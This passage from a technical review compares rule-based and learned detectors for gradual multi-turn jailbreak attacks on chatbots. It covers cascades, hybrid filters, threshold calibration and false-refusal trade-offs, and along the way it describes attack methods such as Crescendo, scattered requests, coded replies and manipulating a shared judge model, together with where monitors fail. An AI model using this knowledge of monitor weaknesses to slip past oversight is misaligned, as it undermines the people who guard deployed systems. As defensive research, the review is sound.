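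CRA-Net had a good AUROC on this data but wasn't ready for use on it. With the threshold carried over from its generated training conversations, the version with the length guesser caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary conversations. With a new threshold it could catch 90% of the attacks, but it then flagged 16.2% of the ordinary conversations. An operator would need some realistic conversations to set the threshold, even if the network needed no retraining.

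Qwen3Guard has the best AUROC, 0.997. Mishra and colleagues also report that it flagged every ordinary conversation at 90% recall, but that figure must be wrong because it is impossible with such a high AUROC. The harmless conversations also weren't matched to the attacks by topic, which may have helped all the learned detectors.

Qwen3Guard did much worse elsewhere, missing 45% of the harmful conversations in Kim's test on SafeDialBench and 79% in Shen and colleagues' test. SpecGuard caught over 96% on SafeDialBench, but Li and colleagues did not run Qwen3Guard, and Mishra and colleagues did not run SpecGuard. These results give an operator no good reason to prefer either rules or learned classifiers in general. An operator would do better to test two or three candidates of either kind on its own traffic, with harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks.

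### Practical differences

The table covers other differences that could affect the choice. "Judgement" marks an assessment that doesn't rest on a direct test.

| | Rules | Learned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Corll acknowledges that rephrasing can defeat text patterns. The fixed formula in Mishra and colleagues' test uses signals instead, and lost only 0.03 of AUROC after rewording. | In the same test, CRA-Net lost 0.16 with the length guesser and nothing with both guessers. GPT-4o-mini stayed at 1.000. |
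| New topics | Judgement: someone has to add vocabulary for each new kind of harm, and attacks will get through until then. | Shen and colleagues' monitor missed more than twice as many harmful cybersecurity conversations after training only on chemistry as after training on cybersecurity. |
| Languages | SpecGuard did well in both Chinese and English, using separate patterns for each (Li and colleagues). Judgement: a third language would need another set. | WildGuard's recall was 29% in Chinese and 49% in English. GuardReasoner's was 63% and 48% (Li and colleagues). |
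| Latency | Microseconds for Corll's formula. SpecGuard averaged 13.8 ms per turn with four processes running in parallel. | 19 ms per turn for DeepContext on a graphics card, 84 ms per eight-turn transcript for Llama Guard 3, and 1 to 3 seconds for GPT-4o-mini (Mishra and colleagues for the last two). |
| Audit | SpecGuard records the rule, turns and text behind each alarm, and every record replayed correctly in testing (Li and colleagues). | Judgement: a risk score explains little. TRACE's written assessment is easier to review, but it may not reflect what actually drove the decision. |
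| Upkeep | Judgement: changing one rule is easy, but SpecGuard's text matchers, relation checks and rules all have to keep working together. | Judgement: each update needs new labelled conversations, retraining and a fresh threshold. |
| Evasion | Li and colleagues acknowledge that published rules could help attackers adapt. Neither they nor Corll tested an attacker who adapts to the detector. | An automated attacker that kept trying got past Shen and colleagues' monitor on most of its goals. Corll adds that users can manipulate a language model acting as judge. |

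## Combining rules and classifiers in one filter

Rules and learned classifiers often fail on different conversations, so an operator may catch more escalation by using both. A hybrid detector is a filter whose decision depends on both, and four designs are common.

| Design | How it decides | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel checks | Both detectors judge every turn, and the filter raises an alarm if either one does, or only if both do | "Either" if a miss is worse than a false alarm, "both" if the reverse is true |
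| Cascade | A cheap gate passes most turns and sends the rest to a costlier model | A good judge exists but costs too much to run on all traffic |
| Learned facts, written rules | Models label each turn, and rules decide from the labels | The operator has to explain its alarms or often changes its policy |
| Hard override | A written rule settles certain cases whatever the learned score | The right action is known in advance and a mistake would be serious |

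### Requiring either alarm or both

Suppose a rule has 60% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, and a classifier has 85% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

If the filter flags a conversation when either the rules or the classifier does, it misses a harmful one only when both miss it. Recall is therefore 1 − 0.40 × 0.15, or 94%, and the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.995 × 0.98, or 2.5%. If the filter requires both to flag a conversation, recall is 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%, and the false-positive rate is 0.005 × 0.02, or 0.01%.

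In 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, the classifier alone catches 85 of the harmful ones and raises about 2,000 false alarms. Flagging a conversation when either the rule or the classifier fires catches nine more but adds about 490 false alarms, or about 54 for each extra catch. Requiring both to fire catches only 51 but cuts false alarms to about 10.

Real detectors rarely make independent errors, because some conversations are hard for all of them. The party planner asks again after a refusal, and that could easily set off a rule and a classifier alike. If the two detectors flag shares a and b of some group of conversations, and r is the correlation between their alarms, the share that both flag is

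ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The share that at least one flags is a + b minus this amount.

| Overlap between alarms | Recall, "either" | False positives, "either" | Recall, "both" | False positives, "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance (r = 0) | 94% | 2.5% | 51% | 0.01% |
| Moderate (r = 0.3) | 89% | 2.2% | 56% | 0.31% |
| Complete (the classifier flags everything the rule flags) | 85% | 2.0% | 60% | 0.5% |

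With complete overlap, "either" gives the same results as the classifier alone and "both" gives the same results as the rule alone. Even moderate overlap raises the number of false alarms under "both" from about 10 to about 300. Requiring agreement is attractive mainly because it nearly eliminates false alarms, but this depends heavily on the rule and the classifier producing false alarms independently. An operator should measure the overlap on hard negatives instead of multiplying two published error rates.

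### Two jailbreak checks in vLLM Semantic Router

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that decides which of several language models should answer each request. The software includes two jailbreak checks, and an operator can write a rule that applies when either one detects a jailbreak.

One check is a classifier based on BERT, typically set to raise an alarm at a confidence of 0.65. The other is a contrastive rule. It compares the embedding of a user message m with two lists of examples, one of typical jailbreak phrases and one of ordinary requests:

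δ(m) = highest cosine with a jailbreak example − highest cosine with an ordinary example.

The conversation's score is the highest δ of any user message so far, and the alarm threshold is 0.10. A message with cosines of 0.62 and 0.41 has a δ of 0.21, which sets off the alarm, while one with cosines of 0.50 and 0.45 has a δ of 0.05, which is too low to do so.

The contrastive rule can't detect accumulated risk as Mishra and colleagues define it, because the highest score reaches the 0.10 threshold only if a single message does. Liu, Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the rule as a defence against gradual attacks in which each message may score below the threshold. Scanning the history does keep an alarm active after the user moves on to something innocent.

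The rule is based on the assumption that a user needs at least one openly adversarial message to steer the model. None of the six questions about the colleague resembles a jailbreak phrase, so the rule would probably pass them all. The BERT classifier might do better because it can take the whole conversation as input. The published tests measure only speed and memory use, so they don't show how much either check contributes to detection.

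vLLM (2026), the project that maintains the router, added scanning of earlier user turns for jailbreaks in version 0.3. That version also has a signal for repeated or rephrased questions, meant for spotting dissatisfied users, which an operator could try as a measure of persistence. According to vLLM's *research* (2026), a feature request from July, the router still had no accumulator of risk across turns. CUSUM would be one way to supply it.

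### What each gate of Cognitive Firewall adds

*Cognitive Firewall* describes a larger "either" design, with four gates that any one alarm can close. Each gate is a separate prompt to the same small language model, Qwen3 8B, and only the rule for combining their verdicts is fixed. Three gates run before the chatbot writes its reply:

- The intent gate works out what a full answer would actually give the user, whatever the wording or fictional frame.
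- The context gate looks for claims of authority or permission that the user makes to unlock an answer.
- The consistency gate reads the whole conversation for gradual escalation or a harmful task split into parts. It skips the first user message because there is no history yet.

The output gate then checks the draft reply. The next table gives the share of attacks in each set of 50 conversations that produced at least one harmful reply. ActorAttack splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, and people wrote the MHJ attacks.

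| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack | MHJ | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| All four gates | 0% | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Without intent gate | 0% | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Without context gate | 0% | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Without consistency gate | 0% | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| Without output gate | 4% | 16% | 32% | 2% |

The output gate prevents the most harm. Removing it lets two more attacks succeed on Crescendo, seven more on ActorAttack and nine more on MHJ. Removing the consistency gate, which was designed for gradual escalation, lets one more attack succeed on ActorAttack, one more on MHJ and no more on Crescendo.

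The consistency gate mainly makes the filter act earlier. It fired first in 48 of the 50 Crescendo conversations, although only five of the 50 attacks worked against the undefended chatbot. A security team would want to know about the other 45, but an operator who cares only about harmful replies gains little from blocking them.

Combining the gates still helps. The three early gates alone blocked 54% of the ActorAttack conversations before any harm and 68% of the MHJ ones. The output gate alone blocked 60% and 66%. Together they blocked 78% and 86%, which is 18 percentage points more than the better of the two results on each set. If the early gates' errors were independent of the output gate's, the combination would have blocked about 82% and 89%, so the errors are only slightly correlated even though the same model runs every gate. A likely reason is that only the output gate receives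 the draft reply.

The context gate has almost no effect on these sets because the users in them don't claim any authority. On 16 separate probes in which the user did, the filter blocked 12 with the context gate and none without it. An ablation can therefore make a component look useless when the test lacks the attacks that component was built for.

The filter's effect on harmless users is much less certain. The 8% refusal rate comes from single messages, and the consistency gate skips first messages, so that figure excludes the gate's false alarms. A six-turn conversation involves 23 checks. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the filter would stop 11% of harmless users.

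The developers also used some of the test conversations to write the gate prompts, but attack success was similar on held-out conversations (4% on ActorAttack and 14% on MHJ). Because one model runs all four gates, a user who manipulates it could disable them all at once. Using a different model for the output gate would reduce that risk.

### The cost and maximum recall of a cascade

Running four checks on every turn is expensive. A cascade saves computation by running the costly check only on cases that a cheap gate finds suspicious. If the gate costs c₁ per conversation, the judge costs c₂, and the gate forwards a share f of traffic, then

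average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

recall = share of harmful conversations forwarded × share of those that the judge catches.

Suppose the gate uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the judge uses 100, and the gate forwards 5% of traffic. The filter then uses 6 units per conversation on average, compared with 100 if the judge reviewed everything. If the gate forwards 90 of every 100 harmful conversations, recall can't exceed 90%, however good the judge is. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives, overall recall is 85.5%.

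A cascade raises an alarm only if both stages fire, so with the same thresholds it makes the same decisions as parallel checks that have to agree. Its advantage is that a false alarm by the gate leads only to a second check, so the operator can make the gate far more sensitive. The rule with 60% recall would be a poor gate, because 40 of the 100 harmful conversations would never reach the judge.

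A sensitive gate would help with the running example. Blocking at a per-turn score of 0.3 would probably stop both users at turn 4. Using 0.3 as the gate's threshold would instead send both conversations to a judge that can consider the restaurant and the gift ideas.

Multiplying error rates can again be misleading, because the harmless conversations that the gate forwards are the ones that look most like attacks. In the example, the gate forwards 4,910 harmless conversations. If the judge flags 2% of them, it raises 98 false alarms, but if it flags 10%, it raises 491.

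*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language models used for penetration testing, expresses the same point in likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and an alarm multiplies the odds that the conversation is harmful by that amount. The gate's ratio here is about 18 and the judge's is 47.5, so an alarm from both multiplies the odds by about 870 if their errors are independent. If the judge only repeats the gate's decisions, the figure stays at 18. When both stages are prompted models from the same family, their decisions tend to overlap in this way. The review recommends a second stage from another provider, one that uses different evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model can't fake.

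The recall a gate can reach also depends on the share of attacks in the data. A gate that forwards 5% of live traffic can forward every attack if attacks are rare, but on a test set that is half attacks, forwarding 5% limits recall to 10%. An evaluator should therefore keep the gate's threshold fixed, rather than the share it forwards, when moving between data sets.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

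*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic moved from two separate classifiers to a cascade. The paper provides the best available evidence on a cascade in live use, although all the components are learned and none are rules. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's older system used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply without the prompt. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the chatbot reply in coded language. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the conversation as the chatbot writes it. It then put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier as a gate. In the final version, the gate is a probe on the chatbot's internal activity.

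Paid testers tried to find high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier as gate | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
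| Probe as gate | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Checking replies in context roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities per attempt. With the first gate added, the system had the same rate and used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A more efficient second-stage model accounts for a threefold reduction, and the gate and other changes account for the remaining factor of just under two.

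The gate didn't save more because the small classifier itself used a third as much compute as the second stage. It forwarded about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the gate accounted for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no extra compute because, like self-assessment, it reuses work the chatbot has already done. It forwarded 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the table.

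The evidence that the probe version is also more robust is weak. At the earlier cascade's rate, we would expect testers to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one isn't surprising. The probe version also refused slightly more live traffic than the earlier cascade. These refusal rates include correct refusals, so they aren't false-positive rates.

A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges gives stronger evidence for combining the two components. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic chose the averaging weights using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably had little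 effect on the result.

The live system uses a similar average for the exchanges that the probe forwards:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are log-odds, so a negative score means "probably harmless". A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −3 combine to 0.3, which still leans harmful. The classifier therefore can't override a confident probe on its own, as a judge could in a strict cascade. The test results don't cover escalation separately, so an operator would still need to confirm that the probe forwards the harm-enabling turn in a gradual attack.

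### When a weak gate limits the whole filter

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested GuardChain, a cascade that checks prompts first with fixed text patterns, then with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and finally with a small neural network on a graphics card. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or send it on. All the tests used single prompts.

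When attacks came from the same sources as the training data, the simple classifier decided 80% of prompts on its own, almost as accurately as the best model tested. But it confidently labeled 72% of attacks from five unfamiliar sources as harmless, so it didn't forward them. It had learned to rely on particular words and classified prompts without those words as harmless.

Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to the neural network raised the cascade's F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. These scores must come from a different setting than the 72% figure, because a cascade that ultimately missed 72% of attacks could have an F1 of at most 0.44. About 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so forwarding 20% of the prompts could raise recall by only about 21 percentage points.

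The stage that uses more compute isn't always better. When Majhi and colleagues disguised familiar attacks with odd spellings and invisible characters, one of the lightweight classifiers beat a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model by more than 26 F1 points. In a test on familiar attacks, only 23% of the errors by a simple classifier and the small neural network overlapped. On unfamiliar attacks, however, the lightweight classifiers failed together.

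A stateless gate, which checks each message alone, is an obvious weak point when escalation is gradual. If it passes all six questions about the colleague, a judge that could assess the whole conversation never runs. The gate needs some memory, even if only a running total or a count of refusals.

The gate's misses are hard to find in live traffic. In the earlier example, the gate passes 95,000 conversations, 10 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.1 harmful conversations on average, so human reviewers would most likely find none. It is much more practical to test the gate on known attacks, including types left out of its training data.

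### Learned labels and weighted rules in R²-Guard

A learned model could replace the text matchers that decide whether SpecGuard's propositions are true, much as a language model supplies the labels in Alamdari and colleagues' system. Labelling errors would then compound when a rule depends on several propositions. SpecGuard's refusal-bypass rule, for example, needs at least a refusal, a request to continue and detailed help. If a model recognises each of these 90% of the time, with independent errors, the rule catches about 73% of the conversations it should.

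Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, soften this problem by keeping the probabilities instead of turning each label into a yes or no. Learned classifiers estimate how likely a prompt is to belong to each category of harm. People write rules that connect the categories, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", and each rule has a weight. The system then considers every possible combination of true and false labels, called a world. For a world μ,

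F(μ) = (probability of μ according to the classifiers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that μ satisfies).

The final probability of "unsafe" is the total F of the worlds where "unsafe" is true, divided by the total F of all worlds.

Suppose a classifier gives a 0.6 probability that a reply helps locate a private person and a 0.5 probability that it is unsafe. The only rule is "locating a private person implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Every world satisfies the rule except the one in which the reply locates a private person but is safe.

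| Locates a person | Unsafe | Classifier part | Rule part | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
| No | No | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.48 |

The probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.50 to (2.22 + 1.48)/5.48, or 0.68. If the classifier assigned a probability of 0.90 to the reply locating someone, the result would be 0.82.

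The number of worlds doubles with each added label, so 20 labels produce about a million. Kang and Li reduce the computation by grouping related categories and reasoning about one group at a time, so two groups of ten labels need only about 2,000 worlds.

Their main test separates the benefit of the rules from that of using several classifiers. It measures AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over six sets of prompts, the best single guard model scored 0.776. Taking the highest score from several classifiers gave 0.816, a gain of 0.040. Applying the rules to the same classifiers instead gave 0.869, a further gain of 0.053.

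A second test provides weaker evidence, though its result looks more impressive. R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of harmful prompts with jailbreak text added, while taking the highest score flagged 74.7%. Both methods used a threshold of 0.5, and the test contained no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false positives. A rule of the form "this category implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe", so some of the difference may reflect a more sensitive filter.

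All these tests used single prompts, so it is still unknown whether weighted rules help across turns. CRA-Net reverses R²-Guard's design. People define its signals and a network learns how to combine them, which makes its decisions somewhat harder to explain than those based on written rules. With R²-Guard, an operator can add a category by training one classifier and writing the rules that connect it to the others.

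### Hard overrides and conflicting verdicts

Operators sometimes don't want a learned score to influence the outcome at all. *ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant that applies fixed text patterns before its learned classifier. If a message mentions a medication near a word for self-harm, the assistant shows the patient's emergency contacts without calling the language model. Messages that match no pattern go to the classifier, which looks for dangerous medical questions that contain no openly harmful wording.

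A hard override, where a rule can block a conversation whatever the classifier's score, gives the same alarms as blocking when either the rule or the classifier fires. The classifier can't correct a mistaken rule, so the filter's false-positive rate can't fall below the rule's. A rule with a 0.5% false-positive rate wrongly stops 1 in 200 harmless users, however accurate the classifier is. Similarly, a component that can pass a conversation without further checks limits recall, because the other component can't catch what it misses. Hard overrides work best for narrow patterns with an unusually clear meaning.

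Overrides that allow a request need more care. Users can write whatever would trigger them, so the permission has to come from outside the conversation.

vLLM Semantic Router settles conflicts by priority. In one suggested setup, a jailbreak score of at least 0.9 blocks the request with priority 1001, and a score between 0.4 and 0.9 attaches a warning with priority 500. If several policies match, the one with the highest priority wins. An operator can also combine a jailbreak score with a topic, for example by using a threshold of 0.4 for financial questions and 0.65 elsewhere.

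The router can instead choose the match with the highest average confidence, but a keyword match always counts as 1.0, so a routine keyword policy could outrank a safety alarm with a lower score. Liu, Chen and colleagues make priority the default for live use, and in vLLM's feature request, hard safety rules also override any accumulated score.

How to settle a disagreement between a rule and a classifier depends on which conversations each can tell apart. At turn 5 of the running example, SpecGuard's refusal-bypass rule fires for both users. Suppose a language model judge correctly finds the first user's conversation unsafe and the party planner's safe. With "either" or a hard override, the filter stops both users. With "both", it stops only the first. A cascade with the rule as its gate gives the same result as "both" and calls the judge only when the chatbot has refused and then complied.

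The refusal-bypass rule is therefore more useful here as a gate than as an override. It can't be the only gate, because conversations in which the chatbot answered without refusing first would never reach the judge. Adding the "whereabouts" proposition as a second trigger would send those conversations to the judge too, but would require a few more judge calls.

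## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors on different turns are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless 20-turn conversations. To flag only 1% of these conversations, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per turn.

Attacks are much rarer in live traffic than in most test sets. Corll's pattern filter had a recall of 90.8%, a false-positive rate of 1.20% and a precision of 81.5% on a test set in which 5.5% of the conversations were attacks. Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and flag about 1,199 harmless conversations, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

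| Share of conversations that are attacks | Alarms that are correct | Harmless conversations flagged per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (the test set) | 81.5% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 132 |

Corll treats the 81.5% as evidence that the patterns are specific enough for production use, but whether they are depends on how common attacks are in the operator's own traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% before half the alarms were correct. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

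### Counting false alarms by conversation

The 18% figure is probably too high for most detectors, because false alarms cluster in the same conversations. Somebody writing a crime novel, for example, may set off the alarm on many turns. An operator can avoid guessing the amount of clustering by setting the threshold on whole conversations. The operator could take the highest score in each of 999 harmless conversations and set the threshold just above the tenth-highest of those 999 scores. A new harmless conversation from the same traffic then has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm at any turn.

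That 1% is an average over conversations of all lengths, so long conversations still get more than their share of false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which deals with control systems, not chat, describes a test that limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how many times the monitor checks. At each step, the monitor computes a number that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. It multiplies these numbers and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α.

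For α = 1%, the product has to reach 100. If every turn contributes a factor of 3, it passes 100 at turn 5. But if ten ordinary turns with a factor of 0.8 come first, they reduce the product to about 0.11, and the alarm then takes seven suspicious turns instead of five. CUSUM's floor at zero avoids this delay but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. The test is also hard to apply to chat, because nobody knows the distribution of scores in harmless conversations well enough to be sure that the factors average at most 1.

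### How Conf-Guard sets a threshold

Conf-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Layer 6 AI, sets the threshold so that the filter stops a chosen share of attacks in time. It works with any score that a program can update after each turn, with low scores indicating danger.

1. At turn t, the chatbot drafts a reply and Conf-Guard computes a score sₜ from the conversation so far, including the draft.
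2. If sₜ is at or below the threshold λ, Conf-Guard withholds the draft and ends the conversation. The last turn whose reply the user sees, written τ, is therefore t − 1. If no score falls that low, τ is the last turn of the conversation.
3. To choose λ, the operator collects n attack conversations and labels each with τ*, the last turn whose reply is safe to show. Conf-Guard then takes the lowest λ for which τ ≤ τ* in at least (n + 1)γ of them, where γ is the target share.

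In the running example, the harm-enabling turn is turn 5, so τ* is 4. Suppose the six turns score 4.0, 3.5, 3.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7. A threshold of 1.0 stops the conversation at turn 6, which is too late. Stopping it by turn 5 requires a threshold of at least 1.2.

With 60 calibration attacks and a target of 90%, (n + 1)γ is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so Conf-Guard must stop 55 of the attacks in time. It finds the lowest threshold that would stop each attack in time, sorts these 60 thresholds, and takes the 55th lowest. If a new attack comes from the same source, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 61 positions in the combined list, so the chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is at least 55/61, or 90.2%. Stopping only 54, exactly 90% of the calibration attacks, would lower that minimum to 88.5%, which is below the target.

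For a new attack, the probability that τ ≤ τ* is guaranteed to be at least γ. This holds even for small calibration sets, but a 90% target needs at least nine attacks in the set. With eight, (n + 1)γ is 8.1, which is more than the eight available, so only a threshold that stops every conversation meets the target.

The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If the attacks are independent and no two need the same threshold, a threshold set on 60 attacks would usually stop between 82% and 96% of new ones. With 416 attacks, the number in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the range narrows to between about 87% and 93%.

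### What the guarantee leaves out

A filter that ends every conversation before the first reply also satisfies the guarantee, because it never shows a harmful reply. The guarantee covers only attacks, and the calibration uses no harmless conversations. Conf-Guard chooses the least strict threshold that meets the target, but if its scores don't separate attacks from harmless conversations, it would still stop about 90% of both. In the example, if the 55th value were 1.7 and the party planner also scored 1.6 at turn 4, Conf-Guard would stop both users there.

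The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration attacks and the new attack wouldn't change their joint probability. This applies to whole conversations, so an attacker may adapt from turn to turn as long as they come from the same pool as the attackers in the calibration set. The assumption fails if new techniques appear, if attackers adjust to the deployed filter, or if hired testers behave differently from real users. The operator also can't use the calibration attacks to train or choose the score, and should recalibrate after changing the chatbot.

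The detection target counts all attacks, including those the chatbot would refuse without a filter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 51% of human-written attacks succeeded without any filter. A filter that catches 90% of all attacks misses the other 10%, which could be about one in five of the attacks that would have succeeded.

The labels also matter, because Zhang and colleagues define τ* by the first reply that a language model labels as harmful. If the model labels the list of the colleague's evenings at turn 5 as safe and only turn 6 as harmful, τ* becomes 5, and Conf-Guard could meet its target while releasing the list. Human annotators agreed with 95.5% of the labels in a sample, but an operator worried about gradual escalation should ask annotators to mark the harm-enabling turn.

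### False refusals and unfamiliar attacks

The guarantee is less useful the more harmless conversations Conf-Guard ends to meet it. The table shows the results when it ended 5% of harmless conversations, the same false-positive rate as in the earlier test of Llama Guard with and without history. The last column gives the target γ that produced this rate.

| Attacks | Chatbot | Got through the best single guard model | Got through Conf-Guard | Conf-Guard's target |
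|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Ordinary | 31.4% | 19.8% | 57.5% |
| Human-written | Compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Generated by Gemini | Ordinary | 9.6% | 10.1% | 73.5% |
| Generated by Gemini | Compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| Generated by GPT | Ordinary | 5.8% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| Generated by GPT | Compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% | 97.0% |

Conf-Guard could meet a 90% target with 5% false refusals only for the attacks generated by GPT. For human-written attacks on the compliant chatbot, the same false refusal rate allowed a target of only 44.5%. When Conf-Guard refused 15% of harmless conversations, 19% of these attacks still got through. The human-written test sets have fewer than 90 attacks each, so these figures could be off by about ten percentage points.

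Much of Conf-Guard's advantage over single guard models comes from a second score, which measures how much a new reply differs from known harmless replies. Those harmless replies came from the same sources as the harmless test conversations, but in live use, a harmless user with an unusual topic could easily look like an outlier.

Zhang and colleagues also broke exchangeability on purpose. They calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, all of which build up gradually. The guarantee held for most of the guard models but failed for some, including Llama Prompt Guard 2. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one set of generated attacks, and the failures occurred on gradual attacks, the kind that matters most here.

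### Combining several stopping rules

An operator with two scores can add them and calibrate the sum. Alternatively, Conf-Guard can calibrate a separate stopping rule for each score and combine the rules, much like the "either" and "both" designs for hybrid detectors.

If the conversation ends as soon as any rule fires, each rule can use the original target γ. The combination stops at least as early as each rule alone, so the guarantee still holds. If the conversation ends only when all m rules have fired, each rule needs a stricter target of 1 − (1 − γ)/m. With two rules and a 90% target, each must stop 95% of attacks in time, because the two 5% miss rates could add up to 10%. With 60 calibration attacks, each rule must stop 58 of them in time.

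This adjustment, called a Bonferroni correction, assumes the worst case, in which the two rules never miss the same attack. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the max-rank method can loosen both thresholds. It ranks the calibration attacks by how hard they are for each rule to detect, then uses the worse of each attack's two ranks. No combination was best in every case. When Conf-Guard checked replies with WildGuard, the simple sum did best on the validation data for five of six datasets.

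### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Mishra and colleagues first set the threshold for CRA-Net, their small learned network, to catch 90% of the attacks in their benchmark. At that setting, the version with the length guesser flagged 80% of ordinary ShareGPT conversations, and the version with both guessers flagged all of them. They then reset the threshold using 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, allowing at most 1% false alarms. At the new setting, the version with the length guesser caught 64% of the benchmark attacks, and the version with both guessers caught 100%.

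Mishra and colleagues raised the threshold only from 0.476 to 0.492, yet false alarms fell from 100% to zero, so nearly every ordinary conversation must score within that narrow band. A slight change in scores after an update could bring all the false alarms back. They also measured the zero false-alarm rate on the same conversations they used to set the threshold.

Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic is still sensible because operators have plenty of it, but the traffic should be real rather than machine-written. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 flagged none of the machine-written harmless conversations but between 13% and 14% of the real harmless ones from WildChat.

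A false-alarm limit sets the minimum threshold an operator can use, and a recall target sets the maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, any threshold between them meets both goals. If the minimum is above the maximum, no threshold meets both, and the operator needs either a better score or a gentler response to alarms, so that more false alarms are acceptable.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

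Timing measures can be misread, partly because their names aren't standard. Mishra and colleagues use "time to detect" for the number of turns left when the alarm sounds, so higher is better. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the number of turns an attacker completes before detection, so lower is better.

A detector that raises an alarm on every first message has perfect timing under either definition. On Mishra and colleagues' original benchmark, CRA-Net with both guessers raised the alarm with an average of 3.65 turns left, compared with 1.83 for the version with only the length guesser. But it also flagged 29.2% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.8%, so its earlier alarms may simply reflect a more sensitive setting.

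Missed attacks can also distort the average detection time. Suppose ten attacks last eight turns each. Detector A catches five of them at turn 2 and misses the rest. Detector B catches the same five at turn 2 and the others at turn 6. A averages 2 turns and B averages 4 over the attacks each one catches, so A looks better. Brown and colleagues avoid this by counting a missed attack at its full length, here 8 turns, which raises A's average to 5 and leaves B's at 4. They also plot detection timing against the share of harmless conversations refused.

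Even a fair average of how early alarms sound doesn't show whether each alarm came in time. If one alarm sounds three turns before the harm-enabling turn and another sounds one turn after it, the average is one turn early, but the second user already has the answer. The share of attacks stopped at or before the harm-enabling turn, at a fixed false-positive rate per conversation, is more useful to an operator.

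### Choosing a response

An alarm can trigger milder responses than ending the chat. Mishra and colleagues recommend four steps, which they haven't tested: warn the user and ask about their purpose, add obstacles such as an identity check, switch to a more cautious model, and end the session if the risk persists. The next table extends this idea, and its last column is based on judgement rather than test results.

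| Response | Cost to a harmless user | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warn, or ask what the answer is for | A short delay | Low confidence and limited harm |
| Answer in general terms | Some missing detail | Low confidence, when a general answer can't complete the harm |
| Apply stricter checks to later turns | Slower replies and more false alarms | Rising risk before the harm-enabling turn |
| Withhold the reply | One lost answer | Moderate confidence, or low confidence if the harm would be serious |
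| Send to human review | Less privacy, and a wait if the reply is on hold | Serious harm that the detector can't judge reliably |
| End the chat | The whole conversation | High confidence and serious harm, or repeated attempts after a block |

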